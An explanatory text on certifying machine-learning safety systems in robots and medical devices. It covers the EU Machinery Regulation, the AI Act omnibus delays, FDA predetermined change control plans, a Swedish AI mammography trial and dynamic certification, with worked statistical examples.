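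In 2025, ISO began work on ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance on legs or wheels. ISO standards usually take about three years to develop, so this one will probably not appear before 2028.

Until then, makers can keep people at a distance. Suppose a humanoid needs 3 seconds to sit down. Someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 4.8 metres in that time. If the robot could fall 1.7 metres in any direction, the scanner has to detect people at least 6.5 metres away. That distance may be acceptable in a fenced area, but it rules out tasks such as handing someone a tool.

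### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

From 20 January 2027, robots placed on the EU market must meet *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. Cars, aircraft and many household appliances have their own rules. One reason for the new law was doubt that makers could fully assess the risks of machine learning before sale, according to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021).

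Under the regulation, errors in a control system's logic "shall not lead to hazardous situations", but there is no target failure rate. If the state of the art makes this requirement impossible to meet, the maker has to come as close as it can. The maker of a network that fails to detect 3 people in 10,000 would have to show that another part of the robot prevents the harm, or argue that nobody could reasonably do better.

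Extra requirements apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour". The maker's risk assessment must cover dangers that could arise as the behaviour evolves in the intended way. The machine must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. It must record data about its safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. For control systems generally, a log of safety software versions must be kept for five years, and no machine may change its own settings in a way that could cause danger, even while learning. The logs are required only to show compliance when a national authority asks, although they could also help connect an accident to a particular release.

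The regulation also determines who assesses the product. A *notified body* is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that gives makers a recognised way to comply.

| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Safety component with self-evolving behaviour that uses machine learning | A notified body |
| Machine with such a system built in | A notified body, for that system only |
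| Protective device that detects people | The maker if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, otherwise a notified body |
| Machine in no listed category | The maker |

The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers networks that stop changing before they go on sale, as most do. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the term depends on a system's capabilities and not just on when it learns, so these networks might count. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties, which suggests that a fixed network uses machine learning but is not self-evolving.

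The narrower reading fits the regulation's wording better, but the broader one fits its purpose. The regulation requires outside assessment partly because standards are missing and methods of risk assessment are uncertain, and both reasons apply as much to a fixed network as to one that keeps learning.

The difference between the readings hardly matters yet for a camera system sold separately as a person detector. No harmonised standard for AI exists under the regulation, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), so the maker would probably need a notified body under either reading. The difference matters a great deal for the warehouse robot, because the narrower reading would probably let the robot's maker assess its own work if it trains a person detector, freezes it so that it stops learning, and builds it into the robot.

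The European Commission is preparing a non-binding guide to the regulation. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that experts had approved four chapters by 5 November 2026, but the editors had not fully agreed on the text about AI safety functions.

### How the regulation fits with the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems, including representative data, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying and simplifying parts of it. The result, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has been in force since 27 July 2026. It changed the dates for high-risk systems:

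| AI system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components of machinery | 2 August 2027 | By 2 August 2028, through the Machinery Regulation |

Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from a German occupational safety body, says this change was long contentious. From January 2027, makers may have to meet the Machinery Regulation for about 18 months before its AI requirements apply. During that gap, they can use any AI Act standards that are already available.

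The meaning of "self-evolving" could also affect whether the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply. As adopted in 2024, the Act treated a safety component as high-risk only if the product needed an outside assessment under its own sector's law. A fixed person detector that the maker may assess alone could therefore also fall outside those requirements.

The omnibus also clarified that a safety component is one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people, or one whose failure endangers them. Software that only makes a robot more efficient does not count just because it is inside a machine. But a route planner that could steer the robot into a worker seems to meet the second condition, unless something else reliably stops the robot. This gives makers another reason to keep a separate safety function.

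Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that medical devices remain directly under the AI Act. If a maker lawfully sells one unit of a device before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new high-risk requirements. A significant change to the design ends the exemption, which gives a maker with a mediocre device a reason to avoid significant improvements.

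### Agreeing model changes in advance

Under the Machinery Regulation, a change that the maker planned is not a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment. The European Union expects the original risk assessment to cover foreseen software updates. But nobody can assess a network that does not exist yet, so the maker can at most decide beforehand which tests the network will have to pass.

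The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, commonly accepts tests on patient data, in which the maker compares the model's answers with experts' diagnoses or the results of later examinations. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a doctor interpreting them. In the main trial, IDx-DR detected the disease in 173 of the 198 patients who had it and correctly ruled it out in 556 of the 621 who did not.

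The system missed one in eight patients who had the disease. That rate can be acceptable in screening because many people with diabetes would otherwise have no eye examination, and a later test may still find the disease in time. The same rate would be alarming in a robot's person detector, because no later test would catch the error before the robot reached the person.

Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, assesses their benefits and risks, and sets out the data, training methods, tests and pass marks for each one. The maker can then release, without applying again, a version that passes those tests.

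Suppose a model finds 90 percent of lung tumours on scans from two brands of scanner. The plan might let the maker retrain it for a third brand if the new version finds at least 88 percent of tumours on scans that the developers have never used. If each version instead had to be within two percentage points of the previous one, five updates could all pass and still lower the detection rate from 90 to 80 percent. The plan also has to limit repeated attempts, because if a maker keeps testing inadequate models, one will probably pass by chance.

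This procedure lets the maker test each software version from scratch, which largely avoids the problem of showing that evidence from an earlier version still applies. A thousand stored scans may be enough to measure a detection rate near 90 percent, and a computer can process them in hours. A car maker that wanted to test each release from scratch for its rate of fatal crashes would have to drive 275 million miles every time.

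### A randomised trial of AI in breast screening

A test on stored scans can't show how doctors will use a model's answers. The strongest way to find out is a randomised trial, which assigns patients by chance to care with or without the model. Because the two groups are otherwise alike on average, a difference in results too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the change in care.

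Gommers and colleagues reported such a trial in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…*. It assigned about 106,000 Swedish women either to screening by radiologists with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists without it:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
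| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In the trial, AI support did not cause more false alarms, and interim results had shown that it reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. The trial tested the whole service, including how radiologists responded to the AI. A test of a driving system's software alone leaves out the people who work with it, such as Waymo's remote assistants.

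The rise from 73.8 to 80.5 percent comes mostly from the additional cancers found at screening. Even if 93 women in each group had been diagnosed between screenings, the share with AI would have been 78.4 percent. Some of the extra cancers may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm. Cancers found between screenings are a better sign of what screening missed. There were 12 percent fewer of them with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a 95 percent interval from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI support is not much worse on this measure, but not that it is better.

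Screening suits this kind of trial because the outcome is fairly common. About 7 in every 1,000 women in the trial had a cancer found at or between screenings. Most missed cancers that matter also come to light eventually, so later diagnoses can serve as a test oracle for the earlier screening results.

Dangerous machine failures are much rarer. Suppose the maker of the warehouse robot wants to show that a new person detector halves a contact rate of one per ten million hours. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement, a randomised trial would need about 500 million operating hours in each group, enough to expect about 50 contacts with the old detector. A thousand robots per group, working around the clock, would take 57 years to accumulate those hours. A trial could still compare more frequent events, such as emergency stops, but someone would have to show that fewer stops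 mean fewer injuries.

### Dynamic certification

Most certification ends in a single decision about a finished product. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) propose that authorities instead approve a system for specific uses in specific contexts, and revise the list as evidence arrives. They model this on how the FDA lets researchers test a drug on a few people under close supervision before it allows wider use.

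One framework describes three stages of testing, and a system can return to an earlier stage. In early-phase testing, engineers check the parts in a laboratory and build a mathematical model of the system. In transitional testing, they take the system into the real world under close control and look for conditions in which it fails. In confirmatory testing, people use the system in the approved contexts while engineers monitor it, partly to find cases where it works as designed but does something its users did not want.

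The example is a delivery drone that must land wherever it is if it loses its wireless connection, and so could land on a delivery robot. The model leaves the chance of losing the connection as an unknown, so engineers can calculate the risk for different places before flying there.

Suppose that the drone loses its connection on 1 flight in 1,000 in the suburbs and 1 in 50 in the city, and that a robot is below it in 1 in 100 of the resulting forced landings. It would then hit a robot once in 100,000 suburban flights and once in 5,000 city flights. An authority could approve deliveries in the suburbs, but in the city only along routes where the drone would land on a roof.

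With this model, engineers can estimate each probability from a modest number of flights without waiting for a collision. But they can safely multiply the probabilities only if they are independent. Tall buildings block the signal, and the streets between them may also have the most robots. If a robot is below the drone in 1 of every 10 city landings, the drone hits one every 500 flights. Transitional testing could reveal this if it includes the busy streets.

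Approving contexts separately also multiplies the evidence needed. Five uses in 20 contexts make 100 pairs of use and context. If a robot is barely too dangerous in every pair, and the authority requires 95 percent classical confidence for each, about five pairs will pass by chance. Results from one context can support a claim about another, but often only weakly, as with the car that had driven safely in winter and then had to drive in summer.

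The comparison with drugs has limits too. The last trials before approval often include up to about 3,000 people. If none of them has a particular reaction, the 3/r rule gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on its rate, so rarer side effects may appear only after approval. Robot software may also change every month, while a drug's formula stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy. Bakirtzis and colleagues acknowledge that the FDA's procedures would not work unchanged for software, and cite them only to show that staged approval is possible.

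Approval in stages is most useful when the early stages limit both the harm from each failure and the number of people exposed. An authority might first approve the warehouse robot at 0.5 metres per second, where its kinetic energy is a ninth of that at full speed. If a contact at that speed would cause at most a bruise, the authority might tolerate one in 10,000 hours. Ten robots working 3,000 hours each could support that figure in a year if no contact occurred. Approval at full speed would take much more evidence, because the robot would need 1.2 metres to stop instead of 0.23, and the target would again be one contact in ten million hours.
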